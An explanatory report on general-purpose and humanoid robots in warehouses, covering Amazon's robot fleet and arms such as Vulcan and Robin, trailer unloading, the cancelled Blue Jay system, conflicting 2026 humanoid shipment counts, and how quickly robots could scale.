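# General-purpose robots in warehouses and humanoid robots: deployment, limits and speed of scaling

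## What is a general-purpose robot, and what work is there for it in a warehouse?

A general-purpose robot is meant to switch between tasks through new software or training, without new hardware. Few robots at work today can do this. An arm in a car factory welds the same joint thousands of times, and giving it a different task requires rebuilding much of the equipment around it. Robot makers are trying to change this with neural networks trained on large collections of images, text and recorded movements. Many are putting these networks into humanoids, which have a torso, two arms and a head-like sensor unit, on legs or wheels. Some forecasters expect such robots to quickly bring the gains of AI to the physical economy.

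Many of these companies want to start in warehouses. The Korean reporter 설 (2026) gives two reasons in *휴머노이드 첫 일터는 물류센터…CJ·롯데·한진 '로봇 전쟁'*: much of the work is simple and repetitive along fairly regular routes, and robot makers want data from handling goods of every size and shape. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* counts about 2.9 million freight and stock movers in the United States in 2025, 2.8 million stockers and order fillers, and 0.6 million hand packers, with median pay between $36,000 and $41,000 a year. Many of these jobs are outside warehouses. Of the wider group of 6.9 million that includes these workers, 35% work in retail and 22%, or about 1.5 million, in transportation and warehousing.

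### One book, six steps

A paperback that will be sold online reaches the warehouse in a cardboard box, in a trailer full of other boxes, and the first job is unloading. A machine has to tell the stacked boxes apart, choose one it can remove without bringing down others, grip it and move it onto a conveyor. According to *Planning, Learning and Reasoning Framework for Robot Truck Unloading* (2019), two of the difficulties are that the robot does not know what a box weighs before lifting it and has to plan each movement fast enough to keep the boxes flowing. A simple rule such as "take one from the top" works well with neat stacks, but *Container Unloading via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such rules do not guarantee the best throughput, and that parcel companies still do some of this work by hand.

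Even so, unloading is among the steps where robots have advanced most. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled base with one suction arm, has unloaded more than 50 million boxes from trailers and containers and now handles about 800,000 a week, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Stretch works alone only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right place, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI.

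Storing the book is harder. At Amazon it goes into a fabric pod, a four-sided bookcase with small bins. Elastic bands across each bin keep the goods from falling out when a mobile robot carries the pod. Amazon's workers store items this way more than 14 billion times a year, and *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine the company built to share the work. Cameras photograph the bins through the half-transparent bands, and software estimates how much room each bin has and how much more it would have if its contents were pushed aside. A planning program then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to one of up to 52 bins. One robot turns the book so that its title will face out, while another pulls the bands open. A third holds the book between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminium plank, checks by touch whether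 the gap is wide enough, and runs the belts to feed the book in.

In 100,000 attempts, the robots put the item away properly 86% of the time. Another 9% of attempts left it in the gripper for a later try, and 5% ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor. These are Amazon's own measurements, though human annotators checked every outcome. The 86% success rate is well below the "over 99%" reliability that Rivière and Denain took from interviews with roboticists about deployments of this kind. Either the machines have improved a good deal since, or the roboticists were counting something else. A person still has to take each item out of its tote (the standard plastic bin for moving goods in warehouses), check it for damage and feed it to the robots, with one person supplying three robot cells.

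When the order comes in, a person or a machine has to pick the book. *Design and Control of Warehouse Order Picking*, a literature review, puts picking at up to 55% of a warehouse's operating expense. In a traditional building, pickers spend 70% of their time searching and walking, according to *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025), and robots that bring the shelves to the picker can as much as double the number of items picked. These robots eliminate the walking without needing hands, but the rest of the job requires fingers: finding the right book among its neighbours, gripping it without dragging out the one beside it, and putting it in a tote. Amazon has an arm called Sparrow that moves single items from containers into totes, but people still pick from the shelves that Amazon's mobile robots bring to workstations.

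A machine can pack an order with almost no grasping. One of Amazon's packing machines measures the order, cuts a paper bag to size around it and heat-seals the bag. Such a machine does not replace the human packer's other tasks of labelling the parcel and inspecting the contents for defects.

The book, now a parcel, lands in a pile on a conveyor for sorting. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how Amazon's fixed suction arm, Robin, handles such piles. Software outlines each visible parcel and classifies its material, since a rigid box and a floppy plastic bag need different grips. It then ranks the possible grips by predicted success, using features such as how flat the surface is and how many suction cups would touch it. The arm executes the best grip it can reach without a collision. It can fail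 to find a workable grip, drop the parcel or lift two at once. In 2023 the Robin arms handled up to five million parcels a day, about six times what the whole Stretch fleet now unloads in a week. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) cut failed picks by 20% by letting a learned model adjust the grip.

Loading reverses the first step, but the robot also has to build a dense, stable wall of parcels, placing each one as it arrives, whatever its size, weight or shape. In July 2026, FedEx announced that it would widen its tests of a two-armed trailer loader from the company Dexterity at its hub in Hagerstown, Maryland, after several years of validation. According to CFi.CN's *联邦快递扩大AI机器人拖车装载测试* (2026), FedEx's chief executive thinks the job calls for a "super-humanoid" with more freedom of movement than a person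 has.

### The machines

The conveyor is the oldest equipment along this route, and it often has a fixed arm beside it. Both are fast and dependable as long as the goods come to them. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) are wheeled robots that carry goods around a building without a driver. Amazon's Hercules is a simple AMR that reads coded markers on a closed-off floor, while its Proteus uses sensors to steer around obstacles on an open floor.

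A mobile manipulator, such as Stretch, can travel and handle objects with one or more arms. Operators can also link such machines. Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026) describes trailer-unloading robots from one company feeding stacking robots from another, so that parcels move continuously through the receiving dock.

Humanoids overlap with mobile manipulators, and a wheeled humanoid differs from one mainly in having a torso and a second arm. *Less than 20 humanoid developers will have real applications by 2028* (Drives & Controls, 2026) presents Rainbow Robotics' RB-Y1, which moves on wheels, as the more promising type. The Korean parcel company Lotte Global Logistics has tried out the Igris-C, which walks on two legs, for moving and sorting goods in cramped spaces.

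### How general is general?

"General-purpose" is a matter of degree, and a robot can be general in one respect and narrow in another. Amazon's engineers designed the stowing machine to handle 80% of the items in a building that holds more than a million different products, including products it has not handled before. But it can only stow, and its plank and band hook would be useless in a trailer. Rivière and Denain call a robot's ability to cope with new objects, environments or tasks "transfer", and they found that developers rarely demonstrate it. They advise against assuming transfer unless someone has shown it.

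The practical measure of a general-purpose robot is the time and money it takes to move it to a new task. This can include new grippers, changes to the building and its software, recorded examples for training, and a period of supervised running until errors are rare enough. A humanoid maker quoted by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says that retrofitting a warehouse for conventional robots takes 12 to 18 months, while a humanoid can quickly start work beside the staff, but the company has a commercial interest in that comparison. More useful evidence comes from the startup Physical Intelligence, which needed under nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of challenges such as turning a key in a lock. However, Rivière and Denain report that the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time, which is too low for any warehouse to use them. The measure therefore has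 to include the time and money needed to make the robot reliable enough at the new task.

Sources disagree about whether a robot's generality is worth paying for. In McKinsey's *From demos to deployment*, the robotics researcher Carolina Parada argues that training on one narrow routine produces a "brittle model" and that exposure to many tasks makes a robot more robust. If so, even a customer with a single job would benefit from a general-purpose robot. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* argues the opposite, that the machines doing valuable work at scale today can do it because they are specialized.

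### The human shape

The usual argument for humanoids is that people built the world to suit their own bodies. Shelf heights, aisle widths, carts and tote handles all suit a body with two arms at about chest height. The IFR, the robot industry's international federation, says only that a human-shaped general-purpose robot "could have an advantage" to the extent that its surroundings suit the human body. A warehouse could then automate one station at a time without changing the building.

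The other argument for a human shape is that people perform these tasks all day, and a robot with similar arms and hands can learn from recordings of them more directly than a machine of another shape can. It is unclear how much this helps. A sceptic in Smart Industry's *Robotics isn't having its ChatGPT moment just yet* expects that training a model on data from motion sensors worn by people will take "years, if not decades", because robots face far more possible movements than the recordings can cover.

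The human shape has drawbacks in balance, cost and complexity. A two-legged robot uses energy and computation to stay upright and can fall if the power fails, whereas a wheeled base stays upright without power. Human hands have more than 20 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), but Automation World reports that most applications in practice still use simple two-jaw grippers because many-fingered hands break and are hard to calibrate. The advisory firm Gartner (2026) says that humanoids cost several times as much as task-specific wheeled robots and deliver lower throughput and uptime, though its public statement gives no figures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks worries about buyers' expectations. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he says that "people see the humanoid form" and expect it to do everything a human can.

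The stowing machine is the best evidence here. A person holds back the band and the other items with one hand while sliding the book in with the other. Inside the bin, the person is still faster than the robot, but the robot is nearly as fast overall because it splits the job among separate devices that work at the same time. A humanoid that copied the person would lose that advantage.

The case for human-like arms and reach is strongest in existing buildings with many small jobs, none big enough to justify the cost of its own machine. The case for legs is much weaker, since warehouse floors are flat. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), who think robots could eventually multiply extremely fast, expect many early robots to be humanoid because today's equipment suits human workers. But even they expect designers to drop the human form later for efficiency.

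### From demonstration to fleet

News about robots often fails to distinguish between four stages. In a demonstration, the robot does a task under conditions its maker controls. For example, the humanoid maker Figure once showed an uncut hour of parcel handling at a conveyor, with a claimed 95% accuracy and about a quarter of an average worker's speed. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated that task "validated in lab" because they knew of no real deployment.

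A pilot is a trial at a customer's site, before the customer has committed to regular paid use. In a paid deployment, the robot does regular work, and the customer either buys it or pays by the hour, month or task under a robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract. A fleet is many such robots across many sites, run as ordinary equipment. Stretch has reached the fleet stage, and Amazon's mobile robots have reached it on a far larger scale.

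Humanoids are mostly still moving between the earlier stages. The Korean logistics company CJ Logistics tested Robotis's humanoid, the AI Worker, at one centre and by September 2026 had placed it in a working warehouse that serves the retailer Olive Young. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, is putting Agility Robotics' humanoids into two more US buildings (Peachey, 2026, *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*).

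As of December 2026, GXO's agreement with another humanoid maker, Apptronik, is a plan for pilots that could lead to a rollout of up to 1,000 robots. According to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), expanded trials begin in 2027, and the companies will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity and safety. The rollout will go ahead only if the robots meet those targets, and would run over four years on a RaaS contract.

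### The rapid-conversion claim

The rapid-conversion claim is that once AI is capable enough, robots will quickly turn that capability into physical work on a large scale. This requires six conditions. AI models must control robots well enough to do many physical jobs, including unfamiliar ones. The bodies must be reliable enough to run shift after shift. The robots must be safe enough for regulators and co-workers to accept. An hour of their work must cost less than the same work from a person or a specialised machine. Factories must be able to build them, and their parts, in very large numbers. And customers must be able to put them to use, which means reorganising work, connecting software and finding people to look after the machines. The conversion can happen only as fast as the slowest of these conditions is met. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives an optimistic version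 of the claim, in which converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years, at perhaps $10,000 each, if robots become able to do many human jobs. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human workers to raise physical output first, with robots taking over later and doubling in number in roughly a year. An interviewee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doubts that the conversion would be quick, noting that Waymo's driverless cars already work and will still take years to spread. Better AI directly improves only the first condition, and can help with the other five only indirectly, through better design and management.

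## Which robots already work in warehouses in large numbers?

Wheeled carriers, which don't have to grip anything, do most of the robot work in warehouses. Amazon, which describes itself as the world's largest operator of mobile robots, has more than a million robots, but only a few thousand of them are arms that handle products or parcels. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, gave these figures to Ars Technica in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

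### From Kiva to the millionth robot

In March 2012, Amazon agreed to buy Kiva Systems, a robot maker in Massachusetts, for about $775 million. Kiva's low, flat robots drove under a shelf, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who took out the goods by hand. From the purchase to the end of 2012, Kiva made an operating loss of $62 million on sales of $61 million, according to an analysis by the technology outlet BTW Media. Kiva had sold its system to other companies, but Amazon soon became its main customer.

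Two years after the purchase, Amazon began developing a successor, Hercules. It carries up to 567 kg and is about 20 cm high, compared with 30 cm for its predecessor, so there is more room for stock above it. Hercules also has half as many parts, so it is easier to build and repair. In 2017, Amazon installed it at six European sites within three months.

The fleet has grown as follows:

| Date | Robots | Average growth since the row above |
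|---|---|---|
| 2012 or 2013 | about 1,000 | |
| 2022 | more than 520,000 | 85–100% a year |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | 20–30% a year |

The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Amazon. The starting figure is less reliable because it comes from a blog post, *Amazon's relentless march towards total global roboticization* (2025), and its date is an assumption. Percentage growth fell sharply after 2022, but the number of robots added each year rose from an average of about 50,000 in the first decade to about 160,000.

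Amazon's round numbers are too imprecise for finer calculations. The company reported more than 750,000 robots around the opening of its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in late 2024, and repeated that figure in May 2025, only weeks before its millionth robot arrived at a warehouse in Japan. It is very unlikely to have added 250,000 robots in those weeks, so the figure was probably already out of date in May.

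There is no precise count of Amazon's robots after mid-2025. If the fleet had kept growing at about 24% a year, it would have reached 1.3 million by October 2026, but Dresser said only that it was above a million. Koetsier, a journalist, guesses "maybe even 1.5 million" in *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (2026). The million robots "deployed" could include machines that Amazon has since scrapped, but Amazon later said that more than a million were operating, according to Market Inference's *Amazon Operates Over 1 Million Robots in Fulfillment Centers* (2026).

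### What the million robots do

Published figures give only a rough breakdown by type. If Amazon has fewer than 10,000 robotic arms, they make up less than 1% of its fleet. Most of its other robots carry shelves to workers, according to a BBC report summarised in InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

| Job | Machines | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
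| Carrying shelves to workers | Hercules, and Titan, which lifts twice as much | Most of the fleet |
| Carrying single parcels for sorting | Pegasus, which has a conveyor belt on top | No separate figure |
| Moving carts to the loading dock | Proteus | 25 US sites |
| Sorting parcels and loading them into carts | Robin and Cardinal (arms) | Robin in dozens of warehouses by 2024 |
| Handling single products | Sparrow and Vulcan (arms) | Vulcan at two sites in 2025 |

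The news site GeekWire also lists Xanthus, a wheeled base that takes different attachments, and Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, which Amazon was only testing. These are the most adaptable machines on the list, but they do not account for the million robots.

Amazon says its robots help complete 75% of customer orders. That figure includes orders for which a robot only brought the shelf to a person who did everything else, so it measures how widely Amazon uses robots, not how much of the work they do.

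Much of the carriers' reliability comes from their closed-off, marked floors, but even there they need people. Products fall off shelves, liquids spill, markers get dirty and robots break down, according to BTW Media's description of a 2019 project by MIT and Amazon Robotics. Before employees can go in to fix a problem, they may have to close a much larger area to traffic, which delays other robots and leaves workers at the stations with nothing to do.

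### DeepFleet: forecasting robot traffic

Congestion gets worse as a fleet grows, because more robots need the same lanes and stations. Amazon built DeepFleet, a group of neural networks, to help manage this traffic. Amazon Robotics' technical paper *DeepFleet* (2025) represents a warehouse floor as a network of points joined by permitted movements. Each robot has a position, a heading and a destination, and may be carrying a load. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

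Amazon's researchers compared four model designs. The one that was most accurate on most measures predicts what one robot will do next, based on its last five states and actions and on the 30 robots, 100 floor markers and 100 objects nearest to it. A simple simulator then carries out the predictions for all the robots, making a robot wait if another has reserved the space it needs. The system repeats these steps to forecast movement across the whole floor. The researchers trained this model on about 5 million robot-hours of records from Amazon's warehouses.

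A different design treated the floor as an image in which each robot was one pixel. It had about nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but its forecasts were far worse, with robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The researchers concluded that giving every robot a view of the entire floor wastes parameters, because local interactions matter most and their effects can spread through the forecast step by step.

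For the test, the researchers set aside seven days of data from seven floors that the models had not trained on, and forecast 60 seconds ahead. The best model's predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, after the researchers had corrected for differences in timing. They also measured how well each model predicted congestion, which they defined as

(*T* − *T*₀) / *T*

where *T* is the robots' actual travel time and *T*₀ is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. If trips that would take 80 seconds on an empty floor take 100 seconds, congestion is 20%. The best model's error was 3.4% of the true value, so in this example it might predict 20.7% instead of 20%.

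These results cover forecasting, not whether robots arrive sooner when Amazon uses the forecasts to direct them. The paper presents congestion forecasting, rerouting and rescheduling as applications the models could support.

The well-known 10% figure for DeepFleet comes from Amazon's public statements. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Soon afterwards, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that it had already improved "travel efficiency" by 10%, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). BTW Media points out that Amazon has not published a controlled comparison of live sites with and without DeepFleet. An earlier Amazon system for predicting delays raised route-planning throughput by 4.4% in simulation.

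Even if the 10% figure is right, it covers only the time robots spend driving. If carriers did nothing but drive, a 10% cut in travel time would let them make 11% more trips, equivalent to adding about 110,000 robots. The real gain must be smaller, because carriers also charge and queue at stations, and faster deliveries help only if the person at the station can keep up. Still, this is a favourable case for the rapid-conversion claim, since Amazon could improve a very large fleet through software alone, though only after spending 13 years building that fleet.

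### Arms for parcels and products

Parcels are the easiest things for a robot arm to handle in large numbers. They usually have a surface that suction cups can hold, they carry a label, and the robot can often take whichever one is easiest to reach. Robin, Amazon's first arm for parcels, had handled more than 2 billion of them by 2023, as Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*. By 2024 the total had reached 3 billion.

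Robin is also one of the few warehouse robots whose maker has published a large comparison of methods in normal operation. In 2023, Amazon's researchers tested several ways of choosing the next parcel, with about 1.16 million picks for each. The best hand-written rule succeeded 92.3% of the time, and a model trained on past picks succeeded 93.7% of the time. This gain of 1.45 percentage points eliminated about one failure in five. Amazon also reported a 98% success rate over more than 200 million picks in regular service. BTW Media notes that at five million picks a day, a 2% failure rate could mean 100,000 failed first attempts a day, so warehouses need a routine way to handle failures.

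The Cardinal arm does a similar job with parcels of up to 50 pounds, placing them in carts that Proteus takes to the trucks. Amazon said that 70% of the items shipped from one site in Nashville went through this system less than two years after work on it began. As with the 75% of orders, people may still have handled those items at other stages.

Handling unpackaged products is harder. Amazon says Sparrow can handle more than 200 million different products, but that figure doesn't measure how often it succeeds or how often a person has to step in. On Amazon's public dataset of robot picks, a baseline program for spotting errors caught only 34% of the cases in which a robot had picked up more than one item, while raising false alarms on 5% of good picks. Sparrow may use a better program, but the result shows that a robot can make a mistake without its cameras revealing it.

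One solution is to store goods in a way that suits the machines. In Amazon's Sequoia system, mobile robots and gantries bring containers of products to a worker at a comfortable height. After the worker picks the goods for an order, Sparrow combines what is left so that full containers go back into storage. Amazon says the Shreveport installation can hold more than 30 million items, five times as many as the first one in Houston.

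Amazon says Sequoia can identify and store incoming goods up to 75% faster, and it aims to improve the cost of serving customers at Shreveport by 25% during peak periods. It has not published the figures behind that target, and Sequoia's effect would be hard to separate from those of a new building and new software. Such sites also depend on repair staff. Del Rey (2024) reports in *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* that a tour of another highly automated Amazon warehouse started late because a robotic system was down.

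### Vulcan: reaching into a crowded shelf

Vulcan is Amazon's attempt to automate putting products into fabric pods and taking them out, which people have always done, even where robots carry the pods. Amazon calls Vulcan its first robot with a sense of touch. The name covers two machines, one for stowing and one for picking. At the launch, Amazon said Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, at speeds comparable to its employees'.

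The stowing machine's results largely support the claim about speed, since it came within 8% of the human rate, but it fell well short of its design target of 300 items an hour. Hudson and colleagues found that 91% of attempts succeeded when there was enough free space to insert the item directly or stack it, but only 67% did when the robot first had to push other items aside. In a separate test at one workcell, a model trained to predict which attempts would succeed raised the stowing rate by about 7%.

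The picking machine has a harder job, because it must remove one particular product without dragging out others. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes a trial in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. Before sending a request to the robot, software checks photographs of the bin to determine whether the robot can identify the product, whether the product is unobstructed, whether there is room to move it out, and whether it has a surface that a suction cup can grip. If any of these conditions is not met, a person picks the product instead.

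When a pod arrives at the station, one arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way. Another reaches in with a suction cup and a camera, pulls the product forward and drops it onto a conveyor just below the bin. The camera tracks the product throughout, so the robot can adjust if the product slips or turns. This tracking alone raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

The commonly quoted 91% success rate counts only the picks the robot attempted. From January to March 2025, the warehouse sent the robot 6,561 requests that had already passed the filter. It attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 4,690, or about 71% of all the requests it received. For most of the requests it did not attempt, it opened the bands but could not find a safe way to take the product. The success rate for all orders in the building would be lower still, because the filter had already sent the hardest ones to people.

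Most failed attempts were harmless misses, but in 26% of them the robot pulled out more than one item. Declining a difficult pick is often sensible, since a dropped or damaged product costs more than a delay. But a carrier must then take the whole pod to a human station, which can add to the congestion that DeepFleet is supposed to reduce. Better filtering makes this much less common. Without it, the robot failed to find a plan for more than 60% of requests.

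The trial was small. The station ran about six hours each weekday and handled just over 12,000 requests in six months, or roughly 15 an hour. That rate includes stoppages and idle time, so it doesn't measure the robot's top speed, but it is far below the stowing machine's rate. Amazon's claim about comparable speeds therefore has much better support for stowing than for picking.

At its sites in Spokane and Hamburg, Amazon uses Vulcan for the pod rows that people find most awkward to work on, which are the top rows, about eight feet up, and the rows just above the floor. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would make human stowers 4.5% faster, because they would no longer need stepladders.

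The rollout has been gradual. BTW Media reports that the pilot in Spokane used six stowing robots and that Amazon planned to add 30 more there and a larger installation in Germany. Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027. Even after doubling, the arms would probably be only 1% or 2% of the fleet.

### Blue Jay: from launch to cancellation in months

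In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms at one station, for warehouses that handle same-day deliveries. *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, by Jacobs, reports that Amazon developed it faster than any of its previous warehouse robots, partly because of advances in AI.

Amazon stopped using Blue Jay in January 2026. According to a Business Insider report summarised in Sen (2026), *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, the reasons were high costs, difficulty manufacturing the system and problems putting it into operation. Amazon moved the Blue Jay staff to other robotics projects. In February it added a note to its original announcement (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*) to say that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations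 but would keep using the underlying technology.

A cancelled prototype is weak evidence about a company's whole robotics programme. But none of the reported reasons was a lack of intelligence in the software, which matters for the rapid-conversion claim. AI seems to have helped Amazon develop the robot faster without making it cheap to build or easy to install.

Amazon's newest version of Proteus will be another test of how quickly software advances reach warehouses. Amazon presented the robot, which responds to conversational instructions, in June 2026 as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). BTW Media says the robot is still in a laboratory pilot and that Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027.

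### Storage and unloading systems at other companies

The most widespread automation outside Amazon is also specialised. The robot Stretch, for example, unloads trucks. AutoStore, whose robots run along the top of a grid and lift out bins stacked beneath them, had more than 1,950 systems in over 65 countries by the end of 2025. One system can contain many robots, so this number is not comparable with Amazon's million robots. AutoStore sells through partners that install the equipment, which has allowed it to reach many businesses that could never develop their own systems.

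Symbotic, which builds automated systems for storing and moving cases of goods, depends on a few very large customers. Its 2025 annual report showed a backlog of about $22.5 billion in ordered but uncompleted work, most of it for Walmart and the joint venture GreenBox. The backlog is evidence of demand, but it does not show how many robots are in operation.

The wider market is growing more slowly than Amazon's fleet. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that warehouse automation orders rose 7% in 2025, but warns that higher steel and labour costs inflated their value. It attributes much of the activity to a few large retailers, including Amazon and Walmart, which can redesign a building around its machines and spread the cost over very large volumes. A logistics company that leases its warehouse and serves changing customers often cannot do this, so in many buildings a robot would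 have to fit the existing layout.

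## How many humanoid robots are being shipped, and who uses them?

Market-research firms estimate that makers shipped between 19,000 and 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, roughly four or five times as many as a year earlier. Chinese industry bodies give much higher totals. Most of the robots were used for entertainment, research and recording training data, and only about 1,100 went to warehousing and logistics. These totals count robots that have left their makers, so they don't show how many are doing useful work.

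### Five counts of the same six months

Three of the counts come from market-research firms. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own figures. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports IDC's figures, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports figures from Smart Analytics Global, a smaller firm based in California.

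The other two counts come from Chinese industry bodies. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports the total from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest count, from the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

| Counter | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Robots covered |
|---|---|---|
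| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | Worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 | Worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | Worldwide |
| Scene Application Alliance | more than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Committee of 100 | more than 40,000 | China only |

The committee put China's share of world shipments at 97%, which implies a world total of about 41,000, more than twice the lowest estimate.

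The three research firms also disagree about growth. Smart Analytics Global puts the one-year rise in shipments at 272%, Counterpoint at nearly 300% and IDC at 432%. IDC's growth rate implies that it counted about 4,700 robots in the first half of 2025, fewer than either of the others, although its 2026 count is the highest. Fortune (2026) reports that IDC counted about 18,000 robots for the whole of 2025, while Omdia, another research firm, counted just over 13,000.

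### The leading makers

AgiBot, in Shanghai, and Unitree, in Hangzhou, ship more humanoids than all other companies combined.

| Maker | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint Research | IDC | Typical models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 | X2 (half-size, on legs), A series (full-size, on legs), G2 (on wheels) |
| Unitree | 5,900 | 7,000 | 5,000 | G1 (small, on legs) |
| Galbot | 950 | 1,100 | – | S1 (two arms on a wheeled base) |
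| UBTECH | 750 | 1,000 | – | Walker S (full-size, on legs) |
| Leju | 550 | 650 | – | Kuavo |
| All makers except AgiBot and Unitree | 4,800 | 5,300 | 11,400 | |

All figures are approximate. The first-column figures for Galbot, UBTECH and Leju are calculated from the percentages in 第一财经's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%* (2026). The bottom row is each firm's total minus its figures for the two leaders.

American makers ship far fewer humanoid robots than Chinese makers. Figure, Tesla and Agility each shipped only a few hundred in 2025, according to Stanciuc's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (2026).

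Most of the robots are small. Counterpoint Research describes AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 as the main models in the market for small humanoids, with strong demand from performers, researchers and people recording training data. IDC counts a robot as full-size if it is at least 1.5 metres tall. 张 reports in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景* that AgiBot shipped the most full-size humanoids by that definition in 2025, with only 1,300. That was about a quarter of its total shipments. UBTECH's accounts show sales of 1,079 full-size robots in the same year.

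Full-size robots nevertheless brought in 41.6% of the industry's revenue of about $440 million, according to IDC figures in CGTN (2026). The mix of sizes can therefore change the average price a lot. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that the average fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year and concludes that robots are becoming more affordable. But IDC's totals for all of 2025 give an average of only about $24,000 per robot. Unless IDC has since revised its figures, the average must have dropped to about $20,000 in the second half of 2025 and then risen again. Buyers probably switched between cheap and expensive models, so changes in the average are weak evidence of what any one model costs.

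### Why the totals differ

IDC reports a higher total than the other two research firms because it counts more than twice as many robots from makers smaller than AgiBot and Unitree. Its count for those two companies is slightly lower than either of the other firms'. One likely reason is the new consumer market. IDC says that makers in China have begun selling small, cheap humanoids online for children's education and companionship. If the other firms leave these out, or haven't yet found all the companies that make them, that would explain much of the gap.

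Shipment counts also differ in whether they include wheeled robots. Counterpoint Research includes AgiBot's wheeled G series and describes Galbot's wheeled S1 as part of the same market. A count of only legged robots would be lower, especially in factories and warehouses, where makers often prefer wheels.

Totals can also differ depending on whether they count robots built, shipped or sold. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its stock-market prospectus, cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Sales were lower partly because some customers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. Counting robots built rather than sold changes Unitree's total by less than 10%, but the difference could be larger for companies that keep many robots for their own use. Morgan Stanley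 excludes prototypes, robots for internal use and trials before an order, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

By the end of 2025, customers had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids in total, about twice as many as makers shipped that year, according to IDC figures in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026). But an order can be cancelled or can depend on a successful trial.

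None of this fully explains the committee's figure of more than 40,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot itself quotes Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 for its first-half shipments. The highest estimate for Unitree is about 7,000. For the committee's figure to be right, China's other makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots in six months. IDC puts shipments by all other makers worldwide at about 11,400, and Counterpoint puts them at about 5,300. The committee has not explained how it counted. Either the research firms are missing most of the robots from smaller companies, or the committee includes machines or orders that the firms leave out.

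The alliance's figure of 30,000 is more plausible. Adding Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot and Unitree to IDC's for everyone else gives about 28,000. This total uses the higher estimate in each case, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

The research firms that count shipments also sell reports and advice to the industry, so a fast-growing market makes their work more valuable. AgiBot uses Counterpoint's ranking in its publicity. The industry bodies exist to promote the sector, and the committee presented its total as evidence that humanoids had reached "full rollout" in real applications, which even an accurate shipment total couldn't show. Company filings are a better check, because misleading investors carries legal penalties. Unitree's 5,511 shipments in 2025 fit Omdia's estimate of more than 5,000, which suggests that the research firms are at least roughly right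 about the scale of shipments for the largest makers. However, their estimates for Unitree in the first half of 2026 range from 5,000 to 7,000.

Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the same five makers in the same order, and both give Unitree a 31% share. This agreement makes the ranking more credible, but the totals remain uncertain because the two firms' counts for Unitree alone differ by more than 1,000 robots.

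### China's share: 78% or 95%?

According to IDC, customers in China bought more than 19,000 of the nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped, or 77.9%, and Chinese companies made about 95% of the total. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers bought more than 85% of the robots and Chinese companies made more than 97%.

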